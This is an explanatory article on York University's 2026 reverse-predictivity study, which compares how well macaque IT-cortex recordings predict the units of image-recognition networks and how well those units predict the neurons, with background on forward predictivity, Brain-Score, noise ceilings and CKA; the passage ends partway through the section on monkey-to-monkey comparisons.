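# Reverse Predictivity: York University's Test of Whether AI Vision Models Work Like the Brain

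## The York study and the background needed to follow it

Reverse predictivity is a measure for comparing artificial neural networks with brains. An artificial neural network, or model, is a program made of connected layers of simple computing units. The models in this study learned to recognise objects in images. Neuroscientists have usually judged such models by how well their units predict the recorded responses of neurons. Reverse predictivity instead measures how well the neurons predict the units. Sabine Muzellec, a postdoctoral fellow at York University in Toronto, and Kohitij Kar, an assistant professor there and the study's senior author, published their results in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 25 March 2026.

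The York researchers tested whether models described as brain-like work as the primate visual system does, and found that they do so only partly. In *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), York University's announcement accompanying the article, Kar explained that the models predict the recorded neurons fairly well, but the neurons predict many of the models' internal features less well.

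The press covered the study in November 2026, eight months after the journal published it in March. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, for example, ran an Emirates News Agency story in Arabic, *دراسة تكشف اختلاف معالجة الذكاء الاصطناعي للمعلومات البصرية عن الدماغ البشري* (2026), on 23 November. Muzellec and Kar (2025) had reported an earlier stage of the research to the Japan Neuroscience Society in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, and they date their preprint to 8 August 2025 on *Reverse Predictivity*, the PyPI page that documents their software. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, had already tried to reduce the mismatch by changing how a model learns before the November stories appeared.

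### Why neuroscientists treat models as hypotheses

A model of vision can predict numerically how a given neuron will respond to a given picture, which a verbal theory rarely does. Experimenters can then check the prediction against a recording. Kar et al. (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits*, described the aim as a model that accurately predicts, for any image, the neural responses at every level of the brain's object-recognition pathway. The best predictors they had at the time were networks trained to sort pictures into categories.

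The resemblance attracted attention because nobody had fitted the units of those networks to a brain. Kostousov and colleagues connect it with the idea that learning to perform a task may lead a network to principles that brains also follow. The models in the York study belong to this family, unlike the "foundation models" of the brain that Meta, Stanford University and others released or began building in 2026, which learn from large amounts of brain data. Neuroscientists also disagree about what those newer models are good for. Natalia Mesa's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether a model that predicts brain activity will also help explain how the brain works.

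Models are also practical to study because experimenters can read out every unit in them, which they cannot do with the neurons of an animal. In *MAPS*, a separate study from Kar's laboratory, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) used this access to work out which pixels most influenced a model's decision about an image, and replaced the rest with grey. Image by image, the model's accuracy on these reduced images tracked people's accuracy on the originals. No one can compute such a pixel map directly for a human brain, so the researchers used the model to form a guess about human vision that they could test on people.

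Many models do well on the usual tests, which makes it hard to choose between them. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, gives the example of face recognition in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). If several models tell faces apart equally well, their scores are no basis for preferring one, and some may solve the problem in ways entirely unlike the brain's. Testing how well models predict the responses of visual neurons doesn't settle the choice either, because hundreds of distinct models do so equally well, as Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues report in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026).

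Kar's reason for the reverse test is that if neurons cannot predict what happens inside a model, the model is a poor hypothesis about the brain. According to York University, researchers increasingly use such models to design experiments on human behaviour, some of them in clinical settings, and Kar's autism research uses models of the neurotypical brain as its baseline. Experimenters who drew a hypothesis from a model unit with no counterpart in the brain would be looking for something that is not there.

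### From the eye to IT cortex

The retina, at the back of the eye, converts light into neural signals. These pass to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, and then to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. *Words as Visual Objects*, a paper on dyslexia, describes neurons at these early stages as sensitive to contrast, colour, orientation and fineness of detail, each within a confined part of the visual field. Beyond V1, the pathway splits roughly into two streams. The dorsal stream runs towards the parietal lobe and supports looking at, reaching for and grasping objects. The ventral stream runs into the temporal lobe and supports recognising them.

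The York study concerns the ventral stream, whose main areas are V1, V2, V4 and, last, the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, on the lower side of the temporal lobe. According to *Evaluating Integration Strategies for Visuo-Haptic Object Recognition*, cells in each successive area cover a larger part of the visual field and respond to more complex features. V1 neurons respond to line segments of a particular tilt, while neurons in the front part of IT cortex respond to whole objects or faces. Neurons late in the stream also keep responding when an object shifts, changes size or turns, according to *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape*. Recognition depends largely on this tolerance, since a dog across the street and the same dog at one's feet cast very different images on the retina.

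Kar et al. measured how well they could read an object's identity from activity in IT cortex. They recorded at 424 sites in two macaques and trained simple classifiers, which only weight and add up the sites' activity, to identify the object in each image. On the control images, monkeys and a standard network called AlexNet had performed about equally well, and the classifiers matched the monkeys' accuracy for about 97% of them. On the challenge images, the monkeys had done far better than AlexNet, and the classifiers still matched the monkeys' accuracy for about 91%. The information also arrived quickly, at a median of 115 milliseconds after a control image appeared and 145 milliseconds after a challenge image. IT cortex is therefore an obvious place to compare a recognition model with the brain.

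### What an electrode site records

All the neural recordings come from macaques. In their conference abstract, Muzellec and Kar report 288 recording sites across the IT cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys did 45 two-way discrimination tasks, one for each possible pair of ten objects. York University's announcement does not include these counts, and those in the final article may differ. In the version of the task that Kar et al. used, the monkey fixates a point and a picture appears for a tenth of a second. The screen then goes blank for another tenth of a second before two objects appear, and the monkey looks at the one it has just seen.

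A site can pick up signals from several neurons, although the researchers often write "neuron" for short. The *MAPS* study describes the laboratory's procedure. Surgeons implant small square arrays in IT cortex, each with 96 electrodes 1.5 millimetres long and 0.4 millimetres apart. Equipment samples the voltage at every electrode 20,000 times a second. The researchers filter the signal, then count a spike each time the voltage falls by more than three standard deviations. The count is called multiunit activity because the spikes may come from any of several neurons near the electrode's tip. The site's response to a picture is a single number, the average multiunit activity between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appears.

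A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, so the experimenters show each picture repeatedly, average the responses, and discard sites whose responses vary too much. In the 2019 study, Kar et al. kept 424 of 960 electrodes. These electrodes provide good measurements, but they sample very few of the millions of neurons in IT cortex.

Macaques stand in for people in this research because they can learn the same recognition tasks and because experimenters can implant arrays in them, which they ordinarily could not do in a healthy person. *MAPS* gives this substitution some support, since monkeys' and humans' accuracy correlated at 0.79 across 40 images, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The York study also included people, but only for behavioural data. According to its abstract, 80 participants performed object recognition.

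### Layers and units

A picture enters a model as a grid of pixel values. A unit in the first layer multiplies some of these values by weights, adds the products, and applies a simple rule to the sum, for example replacing any negative result with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that picture. Units in the next layer do the same with the activations of the first, and so on to the last layer, which gives a score for each category of object. During training, a program compares the scores with the correct labels over a large collection of photographs and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The usual collection is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 categories.

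Kar et al. compare this sequence of layers to the ventral stream, with the earlier layers approximating the path from the retina to V4 and the late layers approximating IT cortex. The comparison is loose because most of these networks pass signals only forwards, whereas the ventral stream also has dense sideways and backward connections.

Muzellec and Kar name four networks in their abstract. Three of them, AlexNet (2012), ResNet50v2 and Inception-v3, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The fourth, a Vision Transformer, cuts the image into patches and computes relations among them. Judging from Kostousov and colleagues' account, the comparison also included models trained by contrastive learning. These models learn, without labels, to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar activations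 to different pictures. All of these are image-recognition networks, so the results are not direct evidence about the large language models that most people now mean by "AI".

### The images

The monkeys and models received the same images. York University lists ten kinds of object: bears, dogs, elephants, zebras, birds, cars, planes, chairs, apples and faces. The main set has 1,320 images of these objects against natural, indoor or outdoor scenes. Some of the images are natural, and the rest are synthetic but naturalistic.

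Kar et al. used a set of the same size with the same ten objects in 2019, so the York set is probably that one or a close variant, though the university does not say so. The 2019 set had 132 pictures of each object. Twenty were colour photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The other 112 were grey-scale renderings of a three-dimensional model of the object, which the researchers placed on random backgrounds at varying positions, angles and sizes. An elephant could appear tilted in front of an unrelated scene, for example, so the background gave little help in identifying it. The monkeys clearly outperformed AlexNet on 266 of the pictures, which were classed as challenge images.

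Another 300 images in the York study show the same ten objects as outlines, drawings, schematic forms and artistic variations. They lack much of the texture and shading of a photograph, but people still recognise the objects. Researchers can use these images to check whether a result depends on the photographic look of the main set.

Muzellec's page *Software & Code* shows how the two kinds of data are laid out. The model's data form a table with one row per image and one column per unit. The neural data have one row per image and one column per site, with a further dimension for repeats. A model needs no repeats because it gives the same activation every time. The tables can differ greatly in width. The 288 sites reported in the abstract would fill 288 columns, while Kar et al. estimate that some model layers have about 20,000 features. For the main image set, the data for each site or unit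 can be reduced to a list of 1,320 numbers, one per image. Comparing a model with a brain, in either direction, means testing how well the lists in one table can be calculated from the lists in the other.

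## Forward predictivity: how models are usually scored against the brain

Forward predictivity measures how well a model's units predict the responses of recorded neurons. Neuroscientists have scored models this way for more than a decade. They try to reproduce the responses at each recording site as a weighted combination of the responses of the model's units.

### Fitting a regression to each neuron

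Many later studies follow the version of the procedure that Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) set out in *Brain-Score*. The animal and the model see the same images, and the researchers then write the responses of one neuron as

y = Xw + ε

Here y lists the neuron's responses, one per image, and X is the table of activations. The list w holds one weight per unit, and ε is the noise in the recording. The predicted response to an image is a weighted sum of the activations that the image produces.

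A weighted sum of model units can match a recording site even if no single unit does. For example, if a site responds strongly to faces and weakly to dogs, and the model has a separate unit for each, a large weight on the face unit and a small weight on the dog unit would reproduce the site's responses. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) called such a weighted sum a "synthetic neuron". The researchers fit a separate set of weights for every site but leave the model unchanged.

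The difficulty is that a model can have far more units than there are images. A layer of 20,000 units needs 20,000 weights, and the main York image set has only 1,320 pictures. With so many weights, an ordinary regression can usually match the recorded responses exactly, noise included, and then do badly on any new picture. Researchers therefore regularise the regression, which means that they restrict the weights. Kostousov and colleagues use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

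Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ Σ w²

The sum on the left adds up the squared errors over the images, where ŷ is the prediction for an image. The sum on the right adds up the squared weights. A larger λ penalizes large weights more, which keeps them closer to zero. Schrimpf and colleagues instead restrict the regression by compressing the activations to 1,000 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and then using partial least squares to predict the neuron from 25 combinations of those components.

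The researchers test the predictions on images that were not used in the fitting. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the images into five groups, fit the weights on four and predict the responses to the fifth, repeating this until they have predicted the responses to every group. With 1,320 images, each fit would use 1,056 and leave 264 to predict.

Researchers also have to decide which layer of the model to use. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, a study of one object-recognition network, reports that early layers predicted V4 better and later layers predicted IT cortex better, roughly matching the order of areas in the ventral stream. Researchers usually report the best layer for each brain area. This slightly inflates the model's score unless they choose the layer using different images from those used for the final score.

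### Correcting for noise

Researchers compute the correlation, r, between the predicted responses and the recorded ones. The square of r is the share of the variation across images that the prediction accounts for. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a neuron's responses to the same picture vary and no model of the picture alone can predict that variation. The best score possible given this noise is called the noise ceiling. Chen and Bonner (2024) write in *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex* that the need to estimate it is widely recognised.

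To make this estimate, the researchers split the repeated showings of each image into two halves, average the responses within each half, and correlate the two lists of averages. If a site responds consistently, the halves agree closely. Each half contains only half the data, so the researchers adjust the correlation upwards with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), to estimate the reliability of the full average. For example, a correlation of 0.67 between the halves gives a reliability of about 0.8.

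Kostousov and colleagues then correct the raw correlation and turn it into a percentage:

explained variance = 100 × (r / √(ρ₁ρ₂))²

Here, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two lists being correlated. A model gives the same activations every time, but a prediction can still have a reliability below 1 because the researchers fit the weights to noisy recordings. Different noise would have produced slightly different weights and so a slightly different prediction.

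For example, a raw correlation of 0.6 might come with a reliability of 0.9 for the prediction and 0.8 for the neuron. The square root of 0.9 × 0.8 is about 0.85. Dividing 0.6 by 0.85 gives about 0.71, and squaring that gives an explained variance of 50%. Without any correction it would be 36%. If the researchers treated the prediction as free of noise and corrected only for the neuron's reliability, they would get 45%.

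The correction becomes risky when the recordings are poor. A raw correlation of 0.3, with reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, comes out at 75%, and a small error in either reliability would change that figure greatly. This is a good reason to discard unreliable sites before scoring. Kostousov and colleagues keep only sites with a split-half reliability above 0.7.

The last step is to combine the sites into a single score. Yamins and colleagues take the median across sites, whereas Kostousov and colleagues take the mean. Schrimpf and colleagues build their neural score from correlations and do not square them, so 0.7 on that scale would correspond to 49% of the variance. Stanford's BBScore, a toolkit for comparing models with neural data, offers 21 measures. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers share a method.

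### From the first high scores to Brain-Score

Forward predictivity became influential because of a 2014 result from Yamins and colleagues. They recorded from 168 IT sites in two macaques viewing 5,760 images of objects from eight categories. They also generated thousands of convolutional networks with one to three layers. They chose the settings of some networks at random, tuned others to categorise objects, and tuned a third group to predict the IT recordings.

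Networks that categorised objects better also tended to predict IT cortex better. The correlation was 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those tuned for categorisation. The best networks tuned for categorisation predicted the neurons as well as networks tuned for neural prediction, but the networks tuned for neural prediction did not categorise objects as well.

The team then built a larger, four-layer network using pictures of entirely different objects from those in the test. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below explained 51.7% in V4, the area that supplies most of IT cortex's input. Only the final regression weights came from neural data. Yamins and colleagues concluded that the demands of recognising objects had directly shaped the visual cortex. Their result gave neuroscientists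 reason to hope that better image classifiers would also be better models of the brain.

As a control, Yamins and colleagues asked how well an imaginary observer that knew only the category of each picture would predict IT responses. This observer did better than chance, because IT responses depend partly on category, but clearly worse than the network. The network's score therefore reflected more than its skill at sorting pictures.

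Brain-Score turned the comparison into a public benchmark in 2018. It began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Kar co-wrote the paper. The original score averaged three measures: how well a model predicted responses at 88 sites in V4, how well it predicted responses at 168 sites in IT cortex, and how closely its pattern of errors on individual images matched people's. The neural data came from monkeys that saw each of 2,560 grey-scale images about 50 times.

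A shared benchmark gives individual laboratories less freedom to choose how they compare models with the brain. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, explain that a benchmark fixes the experimental steps and scoring method as well as the data. Anyone who submits a model must also specify which of its layers represents which brain area, so that recordings can contradict the model. According to MIT's *Brain-Score* page, the platform now covers dozens of experimental datasets and has expanded to language. The page lists the York study among the research that uses the platform.

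### Better classifiers, worse predictors

The first Brain-Score results cast doubt on whether progress in image classification would carry over to neuroscience. Across a wide range of networks, the score rose with ImageNet accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92. But Schrimpf and colleagues found only a weak relationship among networks that classified at least 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The highest-scoring networks on Brain-Score at the time, DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101, were not the best classifiers.

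Five years later the relationship appeared to have reversed. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, examined three sets of IT recordings on the Brain-Score site and found that the more accurate recent networks predicted the neurons less well. They found the same trade-off when they scored 135 networks against separate recordings from two monkeys. For example, a small ConvNeXt network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted these neurons as well as a large ResNet with 84.9%.

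The separate recordings also hint at the cause. The monkeys had looked at many points in each picture, so the researchers could map which parts drove the neurons. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and the surroundings that go with faces, but in the most accurate networks, the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background. These recordings cover only 14 pictures per monkey and 95 neurons, from regions the experimenters chose for their response to faces. Alone, they would be weak evidence for a claim about IT cortex as a whole, but the three Brain-Score datasets point to the same conclusion.

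Artificial networks can avoid this decline. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to classify ImageNet pictures while also relying on the parts of each picture that people had marked as important. These networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than the best of the ordinary ones. The extra training used human judgements but no neural recordings, which suggests that ordinary networks had been learning the wrong visual features for predicting neurons.

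In an update, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) place the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where models explained roughly half of the variance in IT responses. The 2023 network EVA-02, which beats people on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet, predicted IT responses no better than the 2019 network MobileNetV3.

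It is less certain whether scores are falling or have just stopped rising. EPFL, the Swiss university where Schrimpf now works, reported in *New preprint* (2025) that larger scale improved models' match to behaviour, while their match to neural responses levelled off. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, still build on AlexNet, a network from 2012, partly because newer designs predict neurons only slightly better. Either way, a model's accuracy at classifying pictures is no longer a useful guide to how well it predicts the brain.

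### Why a high score is weak evidence

A model can score well on forward predictivity even if many of its units have no counterpart in the brain. The final score is an average over neurons, so it drops when the model fails to predict a neuron. But a unit that resembles nothing in the brain need not lower the score, because the regression can give that unit a weight of zero.

Linsley, Feng and Serre mention watermarks among the features that some vision models rely on and people do not. Suppose a thousand units that respond only to watermarks were added to a model whose units predict IT cortex well. If no recorded neuron responds to watermarks, the best weights for the new units are zero, and the predictions do not change. In practice, the regression has a limited number of images to learn from, so the extra units might lower the score slightly. Yet the model would have become a very different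 account of how the brain sees. Reverse predictivity registers such units because it tries to predict every model unit from the neurons.

The regression's predictions also do not depend on how a model divides information among its units. Rotating the activations replaces the units with an equal number of mixtures of them, and ridge regression gives exactly the same predictions afterward. Two models could therefore have the same score even if none of their individual units were alike. Forward predictivity cannot show whether a certain unit corresponds to a certain kind of neuron.

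A good prediction depends partly on the regression itself. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) acknowledge this in *scaling brain models* by defining a brain model to include both the vision network and the learned mapping from it to the recordings. Yerxa and colleagues object that fitting thousands of units to each biological neuron risks overfitting and amounts to a generic approximation that gives little insight into the biology. Testing on held-out images guards well against overfitting but does not address the objection about insight. A sufficiently rich collection of visual features might predict a neuron's response to new images without arising in the way the brain's own features do.

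Models that score highly against the brain often don't resemble one another, which suggests that a high score doesn't require a brain-like design. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, ran more than 1.8 billion regressions on 224 models and found that very different architectures matched the brain about equally well. The variety of images a model had learned from made the most consistent difference.

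Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, found similar ties in human recordings from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, each containing many neurons. Ten people had watched three-second video clips in the scanner. For each of 47 models, the researchers fitted ridge regressions to the responses to 1,000 clips and tested the predictions on another 102.

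The best-scoring models had little in common. V-JEPA 2 learned from unlabelled video, CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, and VGGT learned to recover the three-dimensional layout of scenes. In human V4, the best version of V-JEPA 2 and a version of CLIP each explained 24% of the variance, and VGGT explained 22%. These figures aren't corrected for noise, so they can't be compared with the 48.5% that Yamins and colleagues reported in monkeys. Höfling and colleagues counted a model as tied with the leader if its average score fell within the leader's 95% confidence interval. By this rule, several models tied for the lead in most of the 19 visual areas they studied.

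With only ten people, the confidence intervals are fairly wide, and a larger group might separate some of the tied models. The comparison could also identify poor models. A family of 26 networks trained on indoor scenes did consistently worse than the rest, and the one that had learned to classify objects explained only 11% of the variance in V4. Linear prediction can therefore rule out many bad models, but it is much less useful for choosing among good ones.

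Höfling and colleagues also predicted one person's brain responses from another's, for 50 pairs of people, and used the average result as a reference for the models. This follows a proposal by Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, that a model should resemble a brain as closely as another brain does. Under linear prediction, the top models matched or passed this reference in almost every visual area.

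One person's fMRI responses are a noisy basis for predicting another's, while a model's activations contain no measurement noise. This gives these models an advantage, so the comparison does not show that they see as people do. Höfling and colleagues also predicted each person's responses from the average of the other nine, which cancels much of the noise. This gave a substantially higher reference score, which they consider perhaps the more meaningful target.

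When Höfling and colleagues switched from linear prediction to representational similarity analysis, they saw no comparable sign that the top models had reached the brain-to-brain level. This method fits no weights and tests whether two systems treat the same pairs of clips as alike. The models fell further short on a stricter test of how each brain area relates to the others. The researchers suggest that a high linear prediction score may be enough to choose a tool for predicting neural responses, but that claiming a model computes as the brain does needs stronger evidence.

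## Reverse predictivity and what the study found

Muzellec and Kar reverse the prediction to account for the model units that a forward score ignores. They use the same images and the same kind of regression, but predict the model units' activity from neural responses instead of the other way around.

### The same regression with the sides exchanged

To compute reverse predictivity, researchers take one unit of the model and write its activations as

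u = Rv + ε

Here u lists the unit's activations, one per image, R is the table of neural responses, v lists one weight per site, and ε is the difference between the activations and the weighted sum. The researchers fit a separate set of weights for every unit, use them to predict its activations for images not used in the fit, and calculate the explained variance. The model's reverse predictivity is the average explained variance across all its units.

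Kostousov and colleagues use the same ridge regression, cross-validation and reliability correction in both directions. Ridge regression is also the default in Muzellec's software, according to her page *Software & Code*, although users can choose partial least squares instead.

Neuroscientists had already considered predicting a model's units from neurons. A 2023 review, *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain and Artificial Neural Networks*, calls predicting a unit from a neuron "decoding" and predicting a neuron from a unit "encoding." The York measure predicts each unit from the whole recorded population of neurons and turns the results into a score for the model.

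Reversing the direction of prediction changes the number and size of the regressions. With 288 recording sites and a layer of 20,000 units, the forward test needs 288 regressions with 20,000 weights each, while the reverse test needs 20,000 regressions with 288 weights each. If each fit uses 1,056 images, the forward regressions have far more weights than images and the reverse regressions have far fewer.

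*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem that shows why this matters. Some similarity measures give the same value after any reversible linear mixing of a layer's units. Such a measure cannot distinguish between any two layers that vary in as many independent directions as there are images. An unregularised forward regression has this weakness, since a wide enough layer can fit any list of responses perfectly. In the reverse direction, 288 sites cannot fit 1,056 arbitrary numbers, so a unit is unlikely to score highly by chance. But every prediction is a mixture of the same 288 lists of responses, so a layer that varies in more than 288 independent directions can never be fully predicted from them.

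The reverse test also differs from the forward test in having noisy predictors and an exact target, because neural responses are noisy and model activations are exact. Suppose a site responds exactly as a unit does, apart from noise, and 80% of the variance in the site's averaged responses is signal. The site can then account for only 80% of the unit's variance. The prediction has a reliability of 0.8 and the unit has a reliability of 1, so the correction that Kostousov and colleagues use divides 80% by 0.8 to give 100%.

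Muzellec and others took a similar approach in code they submitted to Brain-Score in February 2026. They explain on GitHub (2026) that the usual ceiling, which depends on the consistency of the target, makes no sense when the target is a model unit. They use the consistency of the predictors instead and obtain a ceiling of 0.88.

### A model with two features too many

A small invented example shows how the two directions of prediction can give different results. Suppose that four features of a set of images, a, b, c and d, vary independently and by the same amount. The neurons respond only to a and b, some to one feature and others to a mixture of the two. The model has one unit for each of the four features. There is no noise, and there are plenty of images.

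The forward score is 100% because every neuron responds to some mixture of a and b, which the regression can reproduce from the model's first two units. The regression gives the units for c and d a weight of zero.

In the reverse direction, the neurons predict the units for a and b perfectly but can't predict the units for c and d, because c and d are independent of a and b. The four units score 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, for an average of 50%.

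Kostousov and colleagues credit Muzellec and Kar with a formula that combines the two directions into one score, here called bidirectional predictivity:

bidirectional predictivity = 2FR / (F + R)

F is the forward explained variance and R is the reverse. Bidirectional predictivity is their harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average does. In the invented case, it is 2 × 100 × 50 / 150, or 67%, compared with an ordinary average of 75%. The difference grows as the scores move apart. A model with a forward score of 90% and a reverse score of 10% has an ordinary average of 50% but a bidirectional predictivity of 18%.

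Now suppose that a second brain takes the model's place and also carries a and b, but in different mixtures. The first brain has one neuron that responds to a + b and another that responds to a − b. The second has one that responds to 2a + b and another that responds to b alone. No neuron in one brain responds identically to a neuron in the other, but one and a half times the first brain's a + b neuron plus half its a − b neuron gives 2a + b, and similar sums give the other neurons' responses. Each brain predicts the other fully, so all three scores are 100%. A model therefore doesn't score lower on reverse predictivity merely because its units combine the brain's features differently.

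Different models can have the same average, however. Suppose the model mixed its features, so that its units responded to a + c, a − c, b + d and b − d. The neurons would then explain half the variance of every unit, and the average would still be 50%, but no unit would be wholly shared with the brain or wholly unique to the model. To tell these models apart, a researcher has to look at the scores of individual units.

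Duplicate units also affect the reverse score. If the original model had three identical units for c instead of one, its reverse score would fall from 50% to 33%, since the neurons would now predict two units out of six. The model would contain no more information about the images, and its forward score would not change. Reverse predictivity therefore depends partly on how many units carry the same information, which matters when comparing networks of different designs.

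### Why one number for both directions is not enough

Some popular measures of similarity, such as the centred kernel alignment (CKA) that Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, give the same score when the two datasets are swapped. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* that regression can give very different scores after a swap, because one dataset may predict the other well without the reverse being true.

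CKA doesn't predict anything. It measures how alike each pair of images is within one system, does the same within the other system, and compares the two sets of similarities. In its simplest form the calculation is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the two tables of responses, with each column's average subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and is the same if X and Y are swapped.

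CKA is about 0.71 when the brain has two features and the model has four, and also when the brain has all four and the model has only a and b. A neuroscientist would want to treat these cases differently, because the first model has features the brain lacks and the second is missing half of the brain's features. The forward and reverse scores distinguish the two cases, but bidirectional predictivity does not, because its formula is symmetric like CKA's. Researchers therefore still need to report the two directions separately.

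| Invented case | Forward | Reverse | Bidirectional | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain has a, b; model has a, b, c, d | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0.71 |
| Brain has a, b, c, d; model has a, b | 50% | 100% | 67% | 0.71 |
| As in the top row, but the model's a and b units vary three times as widely | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0.99 |
| Two brains with a and b in different mixtures | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |

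Cloos and colleagues showed mathematically that CKA depends on the square of the variance along each direction in the data, so a few high-variance directions can dominate the score. This is why tripling the range of the a and b units raises CKA to 0.99, even though the model still has two units that cannot be predicted from the brain. Reverse predictivity stays at 50% because it scores each unit relative to that unit's own variance and counts every unit equally.

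Counting every unit equally may not be right. Kornblith and colleagues summarise a regression by the share of the total variance it explains, which gives more influence to units that vary more. By that rule, the reverse score in this case would be 90%. A unit that hardly varies may have little effect on what the network does, or it may matter a great deal if later layers give it a large weight. Which average to use depends on whether one wants to know how much of the model's activity the brain shares or how many of its units.

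CKA also gives the two brains in the table a score of only 0.80, although they carry identical features, because it ignores rotations of the data but not other kinds of mixing. That score is closer to the mismatched model's than one would like.

Muzellec and Kar used CKA alongside regression. In their conference abstract, the units with the highest explained variance also had higher CKA values than units in general, which is some evidence that the ranking of units does not depend on regression alone.

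### The software and its four mappings

The toolkit that accompanies the study is a Python package, reverse_pred. Its documentation on PyPI lists four mappings, all of which use the same basic procedure:

- Model to monkey, which gives forward predictivity.
- Monkey to model, which gives reverse predictivity.
- Monkey to monkey, which measures how well one animal's neural responses predict another's.
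- Model to model, which compares two networks or two layers.

To compare a model with a monkey, the user must supply the model's activations and the monkey's neural responses for the same images in the same order. By default the program makes 20 cross-validated fits, so that the final figure depends less on how the data happen to be divided.

The output is a file of explained variances, and the documentation recommends plotting the forward and reverse values as two histograms. This is sensible because an average can hide differences between units. A histogram with one cluster of units near 100% and another near zero would suggest that the model has the brain's features plus some of its own. A single cluster in the middle would suggest that most units mix shared and unshared features.

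The example for two monkeys also sets an option called max_n to 150, apparently to limit the number of sites used. A fair comparison needs some limit like this because predictions usually improve with more predictors. Without one, 200 good sites in one monkey would tend to predict 100 in another better than the reverse, even if the two brains were alike.

York University presents the toolkit as a way for AI developers to test and improve their models. An earlier release, also on PyPI, includes notebooks for reproducing the preprint's six main figures and a link to the recordings, so other researchers can check the analysis as well as apply it to new models. Its documentation describes the method as a complement to forward predictivity. Agreement in both directions strengthens the claim that a model and a brain area share representations.

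### What the neurons could not predict

The York study found that the models predicted the neurons better than the neurons predicted many of the models' features. Muzellec and Kar's abstract describes this asymmetry as significant and reports it in all four networks it names.

All four models show the gap, even though their architectures are very different. AlexNet has eight layers with adjustable weights, while ResNet50v2 has about fifty, with shortcuts that let signals skip some of them. The Vision Transformer doesn't depend on convolution the way the others do. The gap is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one architecture. But all four were trained on large collections of photographs, so the result doesn't show whether a network trained differently would have the same gap.

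Neither the abstract nor York University's announcement gives the forward and reverse percentages, but Kostousov and colleagues report figures for a comparable case. They trained a ResNet-50 by contrastive learning and compared one of its late layers with older recordings from 168 IT sites, made while monkeys viewed 3,200 images. Before they tried to improve the network, the neurons explained only 12% of the variance of its units, and bidirectional predictivity was about 20%. These two figures imply a forward score of about 60%, but because they are rounded, the score could be anywhere from about 44% to over 90%.

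This gap is large, and probably larger than usual. Kostousov and colleagues chose contrastive learning because the York study had found an especially strong asymmetry in models trained that way. They also trained their network on only 100 pictures from each ImageNet category, a small fraction of the usual number. Still, the result is a partial replication, since it comes from a different group and does not use the York recordings.

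AlexNet also received a low reverse score, about 0.10, in a Brain-Score test run that Muzellec and others described on GitHub. Brain-Score has traditionally built its neural scores from correlations without squaring them, so this may not be on the same scale as the 12% from Kostousov and colleagues, but it is low on either scale.

The failure was uneven. Kar refers to "many" of the model's features, not all. The York researchers then compared the units that the neurons predicted best, called common units, with those they predicted worst, called unique units. A model with both kinds can still do well on the forward test, as in the invented case.

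Muzellec told York University that these supposedly brain-like models depend on internal parts for which the brain seems to have no use. That claim is stronger than a low reverse score can support. A low score shows only that a weighted sum of the recorded responses cannot reproduce a unit's activations. It doesn't show how much the network relies on that unit to classify a picture, or rule out that unrecorded neurons in IT cortex carry the same signal.

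### One monkey as a test of another

The researchers had to rule out the possibility that the reverse score was low because a few hundred recording sites would do badly at predicting anything. Neural recordings are noisy, the electrodes sample a tiny part of IT cortex, and a weighted sum is a crude way to make predictions.

Neurons in one monkey's IT cortex should be able to predict those in another's, because the two areas do the same job and developed in the same way, and both animals saw the same pictures. If they could not, their failure to predict a model would mean very little. Kar reports that the mismatch between models and brains did not appear when the researchers compared neurons from one brain with neurons from another.

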